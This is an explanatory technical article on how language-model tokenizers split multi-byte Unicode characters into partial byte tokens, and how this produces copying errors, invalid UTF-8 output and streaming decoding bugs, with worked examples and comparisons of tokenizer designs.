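# Copying errors in language models when characters are split into byte tokens

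## Characters, bytes, tokens and copying

A language model reads and writes text in units called tokens. A common English word is usually one token, but a rare Chinese character, an emoji or a letter from a script that is rare in the training text may take two or more, each holding only some of the bytes that store the character. To copy such a character from its prompt, a model has to produce all of its tokens in the right order. If the model omits a token or gets one wrong, the copy can contain an undecodable fragment, a different letter, or a name without its accent. These errors matter wherever text has to be exact, as in quotations, official records, file names and program code.

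### Code points and graphemes

Computers store text as numbers. Unicode, the standard used for nearly all modern text, gives each letter, mark and symbol a number called a code point, and has room for 1,114,112 code points. People usually write a code point as "U+" followed by the number in hexadecimal (base 16, with A to F standing for ten to fifteen). For example, the letter é is U+00E9, the letter अ from the Devanagari script of Hindi and Sanskrit is U+0905, and the thumbs-up emoji 👍 is U+1F44D.

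A code point is often, but not always, what a reader would call a character. For example, a G with a grave accent looks like one character but is stored as two code points, the letter G and a combining mark, which attaches to the code point before it (Unicode Consortium, 2025). The unit a reader sees is called a grapheme. Some graphemes take more than two code points. The Devanagari syllable क्षि (kshi) takes four: a consonant, a sign that silences the consonant's built-in vowel, another consonant, and a vowel sign.

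Some graphemes can be stored in two ways. For example, é is either the single code point U+00E9 or the letter e followed by U+0301, the combining acute accent. The Unicode Consortium defines the two as equivalent. Different characters can also look alike. The Unicode Consortium's *General Structure*, a chapter of the standard, points out that Latin o, Cyrillic о and Greek ο are nearly indistinguishable in most fonts. They have separate code points because they belong to separate scripts.

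### From code points to bytes

A code point is an abstract number, and a file needs bytes, which are groups of eight bits. UTF-8 is the standard way to get from one to the other. Ken Thompson devised it in September 1992, and by 2025 some 98.5% of websites used it. It writes each code point as one to four bytes, according to the size of the number:

| Code points | Bit pattern | First byte |
|---|---|---|
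| U+0000 to U+007F | 0xxxxxxx | 00 to 7F |
| U+0080 to U+07FF | 110xxxxx 10xxxxxx | C2 to DF |
| U+0800 to U+FFFF | 1110xxxx 10xxxxxx 10xxxxxx | E0 to EF |
| U+10000 to U+10FFFF | 11110xxx 10xxxxxx 10xxxxxx 10xxxxxx | F0 to F4 |

Yergeau (2003), in *UTF-8, a transformation format of ISO 10646*, reduced the encoding to three steps. Find the row that covers the code point, write down the fixed bits of that row, then fill the places marked x with the binary digits of the code point, starting from the right. For é, the number E9 is 11101001 in binary. It falls in the two-byte row, which has eleven free places, so three zeros go in front: 00011101001. The last six digits, 101001, go into the second byte and the other five, 00011, into the first. The results are 11000011 and 10101001, or C3 A9. The same procedure gives the bytes of the other two examples:

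| Character | Code point in binary, cut to fit | Bytes in binary | Bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| é | 00011 101001 | 11000011 10101001 | C3 A9 |
| अ | 0000 100100 000101 | 11100000 10100100 10000101 | E0 A4 85 |
| 👍 | 000 011111 010001 001101 | 11110000 10011111 10010001 10001101 | F0 9F 91 8D |

In a sequence of several bytes, the first is the lead byte and the rest are continuation bytes. The number of 1s before the first 0 in the lead byte, written in binary, is the length of the whole sequence, so C3 requires one continuation byte, E0 two and F0 three. Continuation bytes lie between 80 and BF, a range that contains no lead bytes and no plain English letters. A program that starts in the middle of a text can therefore find the nearest character boundary within a few bytes, and a single damaged byte corrupts only one character.

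A byte sequence can have the right number of bytes and still be invalid. After E0, the next byte must lie between A0 and BF, because a lower value would encode a code point that already has a shorter encoding. The values C0, C1 and F5 to FF never occur. A sequence that breaks any of these rules is called ill-formed.

Under this layout, characters with nearby code points often differ only in their final byte, a pattern that recurs in copying errors. The final byte carries the lowest six bits of the code point, so code points in the same run of 64 differ only in that byte. Unicode also generally keeps the characters of a script together. The main Devanagari block has 128 code points, all beginning with E0 A4 or E0 A5. In that block, अ (E0 A4 85) is followed by आ (E0 A4 86). Similarly, è (C3 A8) comes just before é (C3 A9), and the thumbs-up emoji (F0 9F 91 8D) comes just before the thumbs-down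 (F0 9F 91 8E). The opening bytes of a Hindi letter therefore identify the script but give little information about which letter it is. Any byte from 80 to BF after E0 A4 completes a Devanagari character, even if it is the wrong one.

### Tokens and step-by-step generation

A tokenizer cuts text into tokens from a fixed list, the vocabulary, before a model processes it. The blog post *Representation of Byte-Level Byte Pair Encoding Tokens* counts 151,669 tokens in the vocabulary of Qwen 3, a family of Chinese models. By its figures, 8,501 characters in the main Unicode block for Chinese have their own token, while the tokenizer splits 12,053 into two tokens and 438 into three. It splits none of the 8,105 characters on China's official list of commonly used characters, so only rarer characters are split.

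Some tokenizers build their vocabularies by merging frequent byte sequences, regardless of character boundaries. Others keep characters whole and use single bytes only for characters missing from the vocabulary. Firestone, Ugare and colleagues (2025), in *UTF-8 Plumbing*, show the effect of merging on the opening of the *Rigveda*, अग्निमीळे ("I praise Agni"), using an OpenAI vocabulary called cl100k_base. A reader sees four graphemes, which consist of nine code points and 27 bytes, and the tokenizer turns them into twelve tokens. The first letter, अ, becomes two tokens, E0 A4 and 85. Neither is a complete character, so both are partial tokens, meaning tokens whose bytes include an incomplete part of at least one character.

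The model receives each token as an identifying number, not as bytes. It uses this number to look up an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents the token inside the network. Training sets the values in the embedding rather than computing them from the token's bytes, so the model has to learn from examples that the token E0 A4 begins a Devanagari letter and that 85 can finish it.

Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Transformers*, describe how the next token comes out of this. A transformer, the standard architecture for language models, passes the embeddings of all the tokens so far through a stack of layers, often dozens of them. At the last position it turns the resulting vector into one score for every entry in the vocabulary. A function called softmax converts the scores z into probabilities:

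p(token *t*) = exp(*z*ₜ) / Σᵤ exp(*z*ᵤ), where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary.

The program running the model then picks a token, either the most probable one or a random draw according to the probabilities. It appends that token to the text, and the whole calculation starts over for the next one. A character with its own token comes out in a single step. The letter अ in cl100k_base normally takes two, and its probability along that route is a product:

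p(अ) = p(E0 A4 | text so far) × p(85 | text so far, then E0 A4).

After E0 A4, the model can generate a space or an English word instead of a continuation byte. These tokens always have some probability, however small, unless other software rules them out.

Copying also requires information from the source to reach the current position, which happens through attention. At each position, the model computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector from the token's current representation. To update a position, it scores every token up to and including that position by taking the dot product of the position's query and the token's key (multiplying matching entries and adding the results), then dividing by the square root of the number of entries in each vector. Softmax turns these scores into weights that sum to 1, and the output is the weighted sum of the values. A unit that carries out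 this calculation is called an attention head, and every layer has several, which can respond to different patterns. Heads help with copying when they put their weight on the right spot in the source, so that the token due next gets a higher score. The best-known type is the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current context and promotes the token that followed it. Partial tokens can make the right spot ambiguous. In the *Rigveda* example, the token E0 A4 occurs three times and is followed by a different token each time (85, 97 and B3).

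### What counts as a copying error

A copying error is a difference between a source string in the prompt and the model's attempt to reproduce it. The comparison must use bytes or code points, because different token sequences can produce the same text. For example, if the vocabulary has a token for every byte, the model can also output अ as the three tokens E0, A4 and 85, which is still a perfect copy. Changes the user asked for, such as corrected spelling, do not count as errors.

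Four outcomes need separate names, because they look different to a reader and may have different causes.

| Outcome | Source | Copy | On the screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill-formed bytes | अ (E0 A4 85) | E0 A4, then a space (20) | � and a space |
| Valid but wrong character | अ (E0 A4 85) | E0 A4 86 | आ |
| Missing or changed mark | é (C3 A9) | 65 | e |
| Same look, different code points | é (C3 A9) | 65 CC 81 | é |

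Ill-formed bytes are the easiest mistakes to notice. Software can stop with an error, drop the bytes, or, most commonly, substitute the replacement character � (U+FFFD). A converter that follows the standard and substitutes � must keep the valid bytes that come after a broken one, so it turns C2 41 42 into �, A and B. The symbol doesn't always mean the model made a mistake, because a program that decodes each token as it arrives will also show � for E0 A4, even when 85 follows and the full sequence is correct.

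One wrong byte token, such as 86 where the source has 85, can produce a valid but wrong character. That character passes every check on the encoding, so only a comparison with the source or a reader who knows the language will catch it.

A missing or changed mark is a special case of valid but wrong text. It deserves its own name because the base letter survives, the result often looks like a plausible word, and split characters may not be the cause. For example, Qwen 3's tokenizer keeps the French word *modèle* in one token. If a model using that tokenizer copies the word as *modele*, it has failed to write that token, but a broken character need not be involved. In Devanagari the mark can be a vowel sign, and dropping it changes the syllable, as when षि (ṣi) becomes ष (ṣa).

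If a copy looks the same as the original but has different code points, proofreading on a screen won't reveal the error, which can still break a search, a password or a file name. Firestone and colleagues note that every tokenizer gives such look-alike strings different tokens, since their bytes differ. Some look-alikes, such as the pair in the table, are equivalent under Unicode's rules, and normalization removes the difference by converting equivalent spellings to one agreed form. Others contain a different character, such as a Cyrillic о (D0 BE) in place of a Latin o (6F), and normalization does not undo the substitution.

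### Copying and recall

A prompt that contains 👍 and asks the model to repeat it tests copying. A prompt that asks for "the thumbs-up emoji" in words, or for the Devanagari letter with the sound *a*, tests recall, because the character isn't in the prompt and the model has to produce its tokens from what it learned in training. Failed recall is poor evidence about copying. If a character was rare in the training data, a model may be unable to produce it from its name but still copy it well, because attention can retrieve each token from the prompt.

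Published scores do not always measure either one. In an experiment by Firestone and colleagues, a model had to respond to each of 100 tweets with a single emoji. An older version of the software that restricted the model's output crashed on all 100. A repaired version did not crash, and accuracy was 62%. The crashes were software failures, and the 62% is how often the model chose the expected emoji, so neither result can be used to work out how often the same model would miscopy an emoji.

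Recall can also affect copying. If the source is the opening of the *Rigveda* and the model has seen that line many times in training, a flawless copy might come as much from memory as from the prompt. If the source contains an unusual spelling of a familiar name, the model may write the memorized spelling instead. Invented strings are better for testing copying because the model has no memorized version of them.

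## How tokenizers split characters into pieces

Whether a character reaches a model whole or in pieces depends on the tokenizer's design and, above all, on its training text. Byte-level BPE (byte pair encoding) merges frequent bytes, while byte fallback keeps characters whole where it can. Both methods can split a character, but into different kinds of pieces.

### Byte-level BPE on a twelve-word corpus

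*Faster Superword Tokenization* (Schmidt, Tanner and Pinter, 2026) describes the training procedure. A program first cuts the training text into pretokens, which are roughly words, numbers and runs of punctuation. No token may span two pretokens. Each pretoken starts as a row of single-byte tokens. The program counts every pair of neighbouring tokens and merges the most frequent pair into a new token wherever it occurs, repeating this until the vocabulary reaches the size the developers chose. The finished tokenizer applies these merges to new text in the order the program made them.

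Suppose the training text consists of twelve Hindi words. Every letter in them takes three bytes, starting with E0 A4, so the table shows only the third byte.

| Word | Meaning | Occurrences | Third bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| कल | yesterday, tomorrow | 4 | 95, B2 |
| कम | less | 3 | 95, AE |
| कब | when | 2 | 95, AC |
| एक | one | 2 | 8F, 95 |
| झट | quickly | 1 | 9D, 9F |

The pair E0 A4 occurs 24 times, once in every letter. The next most frequent pair, A4 95, occurs 11 times, once for each क. E0 A4 therefore merges first. The same thing happens in a real Hindi corpus, because a pair that opens dozens of letters outnumbers any pair that belongs to a single letter. The first five merges are:

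| Merge | Pair | Count | What the new token holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | E0 + A4 | 24 | the start of a letter |
| 2 | E0 A4 + 95 | 11 | क |
| 3 | E0 A4 95 + E0 A4 | 9 | क and the start of another letter |
| 4 | E0 A4 95 E0 A4 + B2 | 4 | कल |
| 5 | E0 A4 95 E0 A4 + AE | 3 | कम |

Merge 3 crosses a character boundary. In the corpus, क comes before ल four times, before म three times and before ब twice. At this stage none of those three letters has its own token, and all of them begin with the token E0 A4. The program therefore counts nine occurrences of the pair क followed by E0 A4. The pair that would complete ल occurs only four times, so the program merges क with E0 A4 instead.

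If training stops after these five merges, the tokenizer produces the following tokens. The last word, फल ("fruit"), is not in the corpus.

| Word | Tokens |
|---|---|
| कल | E0 A4 95 E0 A4 B2 |
| कब | E0 A4 95 E0 A4, then AC |
| एक | E0 A4, then 8F, then E0 A4 95 |
| झट | E0 A4, then 9D, then E0 A4, then 9F |
| फल | E0 A4, then AB, then E0 A4, then B2 |

The letters झ and ट each need two merges to become a single token, but the tokenizer learns only the first. That merge joins the bytes E0 and A4, which every letter in the corpus shares. The second adds the letter's last byte, so it depends on how often the letter itself occurs, and each occurs only once. A character can also be whole in one word and split in another. The letter ल is part of a whole-word token in कल but has no token of its own, so the tokenizer splits it in फल.

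Real vocabularies come from tens or hundreds of thousands of merges, so common letters get their own tokens but some rare characters do not. Qwen 3's tokenizer splits 12,053 Chinese characters into two tokens, and each would need only one more merge to become a single token.

### Partial tokens in real vocabularies

Real tokenizers also have tokens that hold one whole character and the start of the next. Didenko (2026), in *Writing-System-Level Tokenizer Adaptation for Byte-Level BPE*, found D0 BE D0 in the vocabulary of GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI. This token holds the Cyrillic letter о and the lead byte of the next Cyrillic letter, and later merges extend it to ов, од and он. The same vocabulary contains 20 D0, a space plus a Cyrillic lead byte, because a pretoken usually includes the space before a word.

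The opening of the *Rigveda*, अग्निमीळे, has two such tokens among its twelve. As Firestone and colleagues show, cl100k_base produces these tokens:

| Token | Bytes | What it holds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | E0 A4 | the first two bytes of अ |
| 2 | 85 | the last byte of अ |
| 3 | E0 A4 | the first two bytes of ग |
| 4 | 97 | the last byte of ग |
| 5 | E0 A5 8D E0 A4 | the vowel-silencing sign and the first two bytes of न |
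| 6 | A8 | the last byte of न |
| 7 | E0 A4 BF E0 A4 | the vowel sign ि and the first two bytes of म |
| 8 | AE | the last byte of म |
| 9 | E0 A5 80 | the vowel sign ी |
| 10 | E0 A4 | the first two bytes of ळ |
| 11 | B3 | the last byte of ळ |
| 12 | E0 A5 87 | the vowel sign े |

Only two tokens, the vowel signs ी (E0 A5 80) and े (E0 A5 87), each represent exactly one character. The other ten are partial tokens, and the tokenizer splits all five letters (अ, ग, न, म and ळ).

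The rules for pretokens help explain this pattern. In *BPE Stays on SCRIPT*, Land and Arnett (2025) point out that the cl100k rules break Hindi words at combining marks. A mark then starts a new pretoken with the letter after it, so it can merge with that letter but never with the consonant it belongs to. Hindi took 0.51 tokens per character in a tokenizer they trained with these rules, and 0.32 with OpenAI's newer o200k rules.

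One early merge across a character boundary can lead to thousands more. When Land and Arnett trained a 64,000-token vocabulary on Thai alone, 42,831 of the tokens mixed whole characters with fragments. Common Thai characters had merged early with E0 B8, the two bytes that begin every Thai consonant, and later merges built on those tokens. The effect is far smaller in a vocabulary that covers many languages. Land and Arnett counted 874 mixed tokens in GPT-4o's vocabulary.

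Other partial tokens are left over from merges, because BPE keeps both parts of every merge in the vocabulary even if the tokenizer hardly ever uses them again. Land and Bartolo (2024) conclude in *Fishing for Magikarp* that this explains many of the partial tokens that rarely appear in training.

In *Improbable Bigrams Expose Vulnerabilities of Incomplete Tokens in Byte-Level Tokenizers*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2024) counted partial tokens in five vocabularies, then tested whether models could repeat text containing them.

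| Model | Vocabulary size | Partial tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 128,000 | 1,224 |
| Exaone 3.0 | 102,000 | 1,222 |
| Qwen2.5 | 151,000 | 1,320 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 131,000 | 1,307 |
| Command-R | 255,000 | 2,956 |

That is about 1% of each vocabulary. Command-R has more than twice as many as the others mainly because its vocabulary is about twice as large.

### Byte fallback

A tokenizer with byte fallback has no mixed tokens, because its training starts from characters. The developers choose a set of characters that covers nearly all of the training text, and the training program merges these into longer tokens, all of which are valid text. The vocabulary also has a token for each byte, and the tokenizer uses these for any character outside the set. Google's SentencePiece library offers this scheme.

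Firestone and colleagues illustrate this splitting with the multiocular O (ꙮ, U+A66E), a letter with many eyes that occurs in a single 15th-century manuscript, in the Old Church Slavonic word for "many-eyed", многоꙮчитїй. Gemma 3, an open model family from Google, has no token for the letter, so its tokenizer encodes it as three byte tokens, EA, 99 and AE. The rest of the word becomes м, ного, чит, ї and й. The letters on either side of ꙮ stay whole, which a byte-level tokenizer would not guarantee.

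Under byte fallback, a character outside the vocabulary always takes as many tokens as it has bytes. A missing Devanagari letter takes three tokens, for example, whereas cl100k_base usually uses two. But byte fallback leaves far fewer partial tokens for a model to learn. Of the 256 byte values, 128 are complete characters by themselves and 13 never occur in UTF-8, which leaves 115 that can be part of a longer character. A model can still produce ill-formed output by generating those 115 in the wrong order.

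In 2025, Firestone and colleagues classified the main open model families, along with OpenAI's models:

| Method | Models |
|---|---|
| Byte-level BPE | OpenAI's models since GPT-2; Qwen, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3; Llama 3; OLMo 1 and 2; Phi-1, 1.5, 2 and 4; Cohere's Command R and R+; Stable LM 1 and 2; CodeGen 1 and 2 |
| Byte fallback | Llama 1 and 2; Mistral and Mixtral; Gemma 1, 2 and 3; Phi-3 |

Models in the same family can use different tokenization methods. Meta switched from byte fallback to byte-level BPE with Llama 3, and Microsoft's Phi-3 uses Llama 2's byte-fallback vocabulary, while other Phi models stayed byte-level. Mistral has also used both methods, and its 2024 Nemo model is one of the byte-level models that Jang and colleagues examined.

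Newer open models continue the move to byte-level BPE. Didenko lists GPT-OSS and Nvidia's Nemotron-3 as byte-level. Qwen3.8 is too, and its vocabulary has grown to 248,320 entries, according to *One Byte, One Token* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2026). Outsiders know less about closed models. In *TokEval*, Meister (2026) compared the token counts that Anthropic's Claude returned for test strings, but could only approximate its pretoken rules from them.

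### Which text still breaks

A tokenizer can split a word into many tokens without splitting any of its characters. Qwen 3's tokenizer splits the Serbian phrase Град градила ("the city was built") into five tokens, a fertility of 2.5 tokens per word, and each token consists of whole characters. Fertility therefore measures how finely a tokenizer cuts words, but gives little information about where the cuts fall.

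Meister directly measured the share of multi-byte characters that a tokenizer splits. On translated sentences in 31 languages, Llama 3's tokenizer split 13.7% of these characters and Mistral-Nemo's split 0.8%. The two vocabularies have almost the same size and number of partial tokens, so the number of partial tokens in a vocabulary is a poor predictor of how often the tokenizer uses them on ordinary text.

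The tokenizer's training text matters much more. Meister also trained byte-level tokenizers, each with about 128,000 tokens, that differed mainly in their training text. One trained only on English split 28.7% of multi-byte characters, while one trained on a mixture that included English and 30 other languages split 3.1%.

Older and smaller vocabularies can do far worse. In *Efficiency Measured in English*, Pramod (2026) compared three tokenizers on eleven scripts, using 400 sentences for each. One tokenizer is from TinyLlama, a small model with 1.1 billion parameters, and uses Llama 2's 32,000-token vocabulary with byte fallback. The other two are from mBERT, an older multilingual model from Google, and MuRIL, a Google model made for Indian languages.

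| Script | TinyLlama: tokens per word | TinyLlama: share of tokens that are single bytes | mBERT: tokens per word | MuRIL: tokens per word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latin | 1.34 | 0% | 1.32 | 1.23 |
| Perso-Arabic | 4.84 | 9.8% | 1.77 | 1.25 |
| Devanagari | 6.67 | 9.6% | 2.70 | 1.40 |
| Bengali | 9.59 | 40.3% | 3.74 | 1.45 |
| Tamil | 11.32 | 19.7% | 3.87 | 1.69 |
| Gurmukhi | 11.57 | 81.7% | 2.73 | 1.34 |
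| Malayalam | 11.79 | 18.1% | 5.22 | 2.26 |
| Gujarati | 15.42 | 89.3% | 3.53 | 1.50 |
| Odia | 18.02 | 93.6% | 1.10 | 1.59 |
| Telugu | 21.04 | 91.2% | 3.85 | 2.02 |
| Kannada | 22.60 | 89.4% | 4.32 | 1.75 |

TinyLlama's vocabulary contains no Odia characters, so the model receives Odia as bytes. Odia words in the sample average about 18.1 bytes and 18.02 tokens. The model's context window of 2,048 tokens holds about 1,528 words in Latin script and about 91 in Kannada.

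Tamil and Gurmukhi have nearly the same fertility in TinyLlama, but single bytes make up a fifth of the Tamil tokens and four fifths of the Gurmukhi ones. The tokenizer mostly splits Tamil words between characters and Gurmukhi words inside them, a difference that fertility does not measure.

mBERT's 1.10 for Odia, its best score on any script, is the most misleading number in the table. mBERT has no byte fallback and no Odia vocabulary, so it replaces nearly every Odia word with a marker for unknown text. Pramod found that 87.9% of its Odia tokens were such markers. This is worse for copying than any number of byte tokens, because the marker is the same for every unknown word and the model never receives the original spelling. A sequence of bytes still contains everything needed to reproduce that spelling.

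TinyLlama's figures describe a vocabulary from 2023 and should not be generalized to current tokenizers. *Tokka-Bench* (Gubler, 2026) compared seven tokenizers from 2019 to 2025 on two megabytes of text per language. For Hindi, GPT-2 averaged 1.7 bytes per token, which is less than one letter, and Gemma 3 averaged 9.3, or about three letters. Gubler also found that a larger vocabulary does not automatically help every language. Kimi K2, a Chinese model, has a smaller vocabulary than Gemma 3 (164,000 tokens versus 262,000) but concentrates it on Chinese, where it does notably well.

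Tokenizers now rarely split Chinese characters in ordinary text. While converting Qwen3.8 to a model that reads one byte at a time, Zhang and colleagues found that its tokenizer never breaks 99.4% of Chinese characters into bytes. Qwen 3's tokenizer, by contrast, splits more than half of the 20,992 characters in the main Chinese block. Qwen3.8 has a larger vocabulary, but the figures differ mainly because they count different things. The Qwen 3 figure counts every character in the block once, including thousands that hardly anyone writes. The Qwen3.8 figure reflects running text, where a few thousand common characters make up almost everything. A list of personal names or an edition of a classical text can still contain several split characters, though a novel may have none.

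Tokenizers still split the characters of some scripts into single bytes, even in everyday text. *Universal Byte-Level Encoding* (2026) describes a byte-level vocabulary of 64,000 tokens, trained on 101 languages, that used three tokens per character for short words in Ol Chiki and Tifinagh. People write Santali, a language of eastern India, in Ol Chiki, and Berber languages of North Africa in Tifinagh. The tokenizer had learned neither of the two merges needed to join a character's three bytes into one token. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) compared 169 scripts across four tokenizers and found that token counts formed two separate clusters, one for scripts with learned tokens and one for scripts that the tokenizers break into raw bytes.

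In current models with large vocabularies, the tokenizer is most likely to split rare Chinese characters and characters from scripts that seldom appear on the web. It may also split emoji, because most take four bytes and so need three merges to become one token.

### Keeping characters whole

Developers can prevent mixed tokens by restricting which merges the training program may make. Land and Arnett tested a rule for byte-level BPE that allows only merges inside one character, from left to right, and merges between sequences of complete characters. In the twelve-word example, the rule would allow the tokens E0 A4 and क but forbid merge 3, which joins क to the start of the next letter. It would also forbid GPT-OSS's token that combines a space with a Cyrillic lead byte.

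Their second design, SCRIPT-BPE, writes every character as two tokens instead of starting from UTF-8 bytes. A block token gives the script and the general type of character, such as "Devanagari, letters and marks", and an index token gives the character's place within that block. There are 468 block tokens and 1,448 index tokens. Training may only merge a block token with an index token, which produces one whole character, or merge whole characters with each other.

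Land and Arnett trained tokenizers for twelve languages separately, with and without the restriction on merges. The averages were:

| Starting units and pretoken rules | Partial tokens, unrestricted | Partial tokens, restricted | Tokens per character, unrestricted | Tokens per character, restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bytes, cl100k rules | 1,678 | 209 | 0.333 | 0.332 |
| Bytes, o200k rules | 5,193 | 183 | 0.282 | 0.280 |
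| SCRIPT, its own rules | 6,048 | 0 | 0.293 | 0.289 |
| SCRIPT, o200k rules | 8,062 | 0 | 0.284 | 0.280 |

The restriction made the tokenized text slightly shorter in all four cases, so mixed tokens were not improving compression. The 183 to 209 partial tokens that remain in the byte-level versions are presumably pieces such as E0 A4. The rule has to permit these because building a three-byte character requires an intermediate step.

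SCRIPT-BPE prevents tokens that combine the end of one character with the beginning of another, but it still splits a character into two tokens if the character is too rare to have been merged into one. A model could then choose the right block and the wrong index, producing a valid but wrong character. In Meister's comparison, tokenizers with SCRIPT encoding split only 0.1% of multi-byte characters.

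The drawbacks are modest. At 256,000 merges, the restriction increased the training time of a byte-level tokenizer with the o200k rules from 5.8 to 8.0 hours on one processor, though it shortened training for SCRIPT. With its own pretoken rules, SCRIPT used about 5% more tokens than the best byte-level version for Chinese and about 1% more for English. With the o200k rules, the difference almost disappeared.

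Land and Arnett did not train any language models, but Meister trained models with 1.27 billion parameters each and compared them in bits per byte, the average number of bits a model needs to encode each byte of a text, where lower is better. On the 31 languages in the training data, a model with SCRIPT encoding nearly tied with a comparable byte-level model, scoring 1.157 against 1.159. On 215 languages, most of them absent from the training data, SCRIPT was slightly worse, at 2.657 against 2.638. Meister explains that text in an unfamiliar script turns into block tokens that rarely or never appeared in training, while the byte tokens did appear in text from other languages. These scores measure how well a model predicts text and don't show whether it copies better.

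Another way to protect character boundaries is to make each character its own pretoken, as Schmidt and colleagues do for Chinese, Japanese, Thai, Burmese, Khmer and Lao, which have no spaces between words. Merges cannot cross pretoken boundaries, so mixed tokens cannot form. A second round of training then joins whole characters into words and phrases. The two rounds together took about ten minutes of processor time on one gigabyte of text, compared with about one minute for ordinary BPE.

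*Universal Byte-Level Encoding* reduces the number of merges a character needs by storing some scripts in UTF-16, which uses two bytes for most characters. One merge is then enough where UTF-8 needs two. This cut a 24-character piece of Ol Chiki text from 63 tokens to 39, though some of the saving came from merges across characters, which the method doesn't forbid.

All of these designs are easiest to adopt before a model is trained. A new tokenizer changes the meaning of nearly every token number, so a trained model's embeddings no longer match its input. Deleting the partial tokens from an existing vocabulary is also difficult, because larger tokens depend on them. In GPT-OSS, the tokens for Cyrillic letters with a space in front are built from the token 20 D0, and the tokenizer can't produce them without it. Didenko's method for adapting a tokenizer to Ukrainian therefore rebuilds the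 Cyrillic part of the vocabulary from single letters upward. For GPT-OSS, it kept the old numbers for 77.3% of the vocabulary entries and cut the number of tokens in Ukrainian text by 36.6%. Didenko did not retrain the model, so it is still unknown how much training the model would need to learn the new tokens.

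## Output bytes that do not form valid text

Partial tokens let a model output bytes that no program can decode as text. Firestone and colleagues proved that this can happen with any vocabulary that contains even one ill-formed token, meaning a token whose bytes are not valid UTF-8 by themselves. But a � on the screen often has a different cause. The model may have produced the right tokens, which the software then decoded incorrectly.

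### What the theorem establishes

Softmax gives every token in a model's vocabulary some probability, so the model's own calculation does not rule out any sequence of tokens. If the vocabulary contains the token E0 A4, the model can output that token alone, which is not valid UTF-8.

Byte-level BPE and byte fallback can equally produce invalid text, because one ill-formed token in the vocabulary is enough to make it possible. A byte-level vocabulary has tokens such as E0 A4. A byte-fallback vocabulary has the single-byte tokens from 80 to FF, none of which is a character by itself. Gemma 3 writes the multiocular O (ꙮ) as EA, 99 and AE, but its vocabulary also allows it to write EA and then a space.

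A vocabulary made only of whole characters would avoid the problem, but it would need more than a million entries to cover every possible input, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Byte-level Tokenizers Unavoidably Enable LLMs to Generate Ill-formed UTF-8*. That is about four times the size of Gemma 3's vocabulary. A smaller vocabulary of whole characters cannot represent some inputs.

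The theorem gives no error rate, but one copying test suggests that the rate can be very low. Zhang and colleagues had the original Qwen3.8 recite a list of 12,126 Chinese characters twice, with no safeguard against invalid bytes, and found no invalid bytes in its output. However, Qwen3.8's tokenizer keeps most Chinese characters whole, so the result is weak evidence about scripts that the tokenizer regularly splits. The model also took the most probable token at every step, and random sampling would have made improbable bytes more likely to appear.

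### What a replacement character hides

The number of � symbols does not show how many bytes were wrong. The Unicode Consortium lets a decoder turn the bytes F0 80 80 41 into one � and an A, or into three � and an A. It also describes a more uniform practice, which web standards require and more and more software follows. Under this practice, a run of bytes that could have begun a valid character becomes one �, and every other invalid byte becomes a separate �. E0 A4 followed by a space gives one �. E0 80 gives two, because no valid character begins with those bytes.

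Every � is the same code point, so a program that receives only the decoded text can't recover the original bytes. Deleting the invalid bytes loses the same information and leaves no sign of the damage. Firestone and colleagues cite the Unicode standard's warning that silent deletion can join the text on either side of the gap and give it a new meaning, which is especially dangerous in program code.

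### The right tokens, decoded one at a time

Chat programs usually stream their output, which means that they show text while the model is still generating it. The simplest way to do this is to decode each token as it arrives and add the result to the text. This fails for any character split across tokens, such as अ in OpenAI's cl100k_base vocabulary:

| Method | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
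| Decode each token, then join the text | decode(E0 A4) + decode(85) | �� |
| Join the bytes, then decode | decode(E0 A4 85) | अ |

The model's output is the same in both rows. Firestone and colleagues prove more generally that decoding two pieces separately does not always give the same text as decoding them together. The two results agree when every token ends at a character boundary, as in the Serbian phrase Град градила with Qwen 3's tokenizer. English text almost always meets this condition, so a developer who tests only in English may never see the bug.

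Decoding tokens one by one can corrupt text that the model copied correctly. For example, the opening of the *Rigveda*, अग्निमीळे, takes twelve tokens. If a program decodes them separately, the output contains ten � symbols and four combining marks, but none of the five letters.

In 2023, a user reported missing and garbled characters in text streamed from TGI, a program from the company Hugging Face that runs language models on servers. The fix adopted there spread to three similar programs, vLLM, OpenLLM and SGLang, which had the same problem. It holds tokens back until they form complete characters, using two positions in the list of tokens. Position *j* marks the end of the text already sent to the user, and position *i* marks a point slightly earlier. Both start at 0. Each time a token arrives, the program does the following:

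1. It decodes the tokens from *i* to *j*, which gives the most recent text the user has already received.
2. It decodes the tokens from *i* to the end, including the new one.
3. If the second text is longer than the first and does not end in �, the program sends the extra part. It then moves *i* to the old value of *j*, and *j* to the end of the list.
4. Otherwise it sends nothing and waits for another token.

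On the first six tokens of the *Rigveda* line, the procedure runs like this:

| New token | Text decoded from *i* to the end | Text sent | *i* and *j* afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| E0 A4 | � | nothing | 0, 0 |
| 85 | अ | अ | 0, 2 |
| E0 A4 | अ� | nothing | 0, 2 |
| 97 | अग | ग | 2, 4 |
| E0 A5 8D E0 A4 | ग्� | nothing | 2, 4 |
| A8 | ग्न | the vowel-silencing sign and न | 4, 6 |

The fifth token contains a complete combining mark and the start of the next letter. Because the letter is incomplete, the program holds back the mark too, and the user sees both one step later.

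Decoding some of the old text again is meant to keep the spacing correct. According to comments in vLLM's source code, some decoders add or remove a space depending on the neighbouring tokens, so a token decoded without its neighbours could gain or lose a space.

The same source code distinguishes between two causes of �. At the end of the text, the symbol may only mean that a character is unfinished. In the middle, it probably means that the model generated an invalid token. If a model writes the bytes E0 A4 and then a space, the decoded text ends in a space rather than �, so the program sends both. Buffering therefore hides the � while a character is unfinished but still shows it when the output is invalid.

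Developers no longer have to write this procedure themselves. The *Decoders* page in the documentation for Hugging Face's tokenizer library describes a streaming decoder that returns nothing until it has enough tokens to form valid text.

### Where buffering falls short

Output can also stop in the middle of a character, usually because it has reached a length limit. Mozilla tests for this in Firefox, which can run small language models inside the browser. Its test model always generates the same four byte tokens, E5, 97, A3 and 80. The first three form the Chinese character 嗣, and the fourth is a stray continuation byte. By stopping the model at different points, the test covers three situations that used to cause the same error message:

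| Situation | Tokens generated | Required output |
|---|---|---|
| The character arrives in three pieces | E5, 97, A3 | 嗣 |
| Generation stops too early | E5, 97 | nothing |
| The model generates an invalid byte | E5, 97, A3, 80 | 嗣� |

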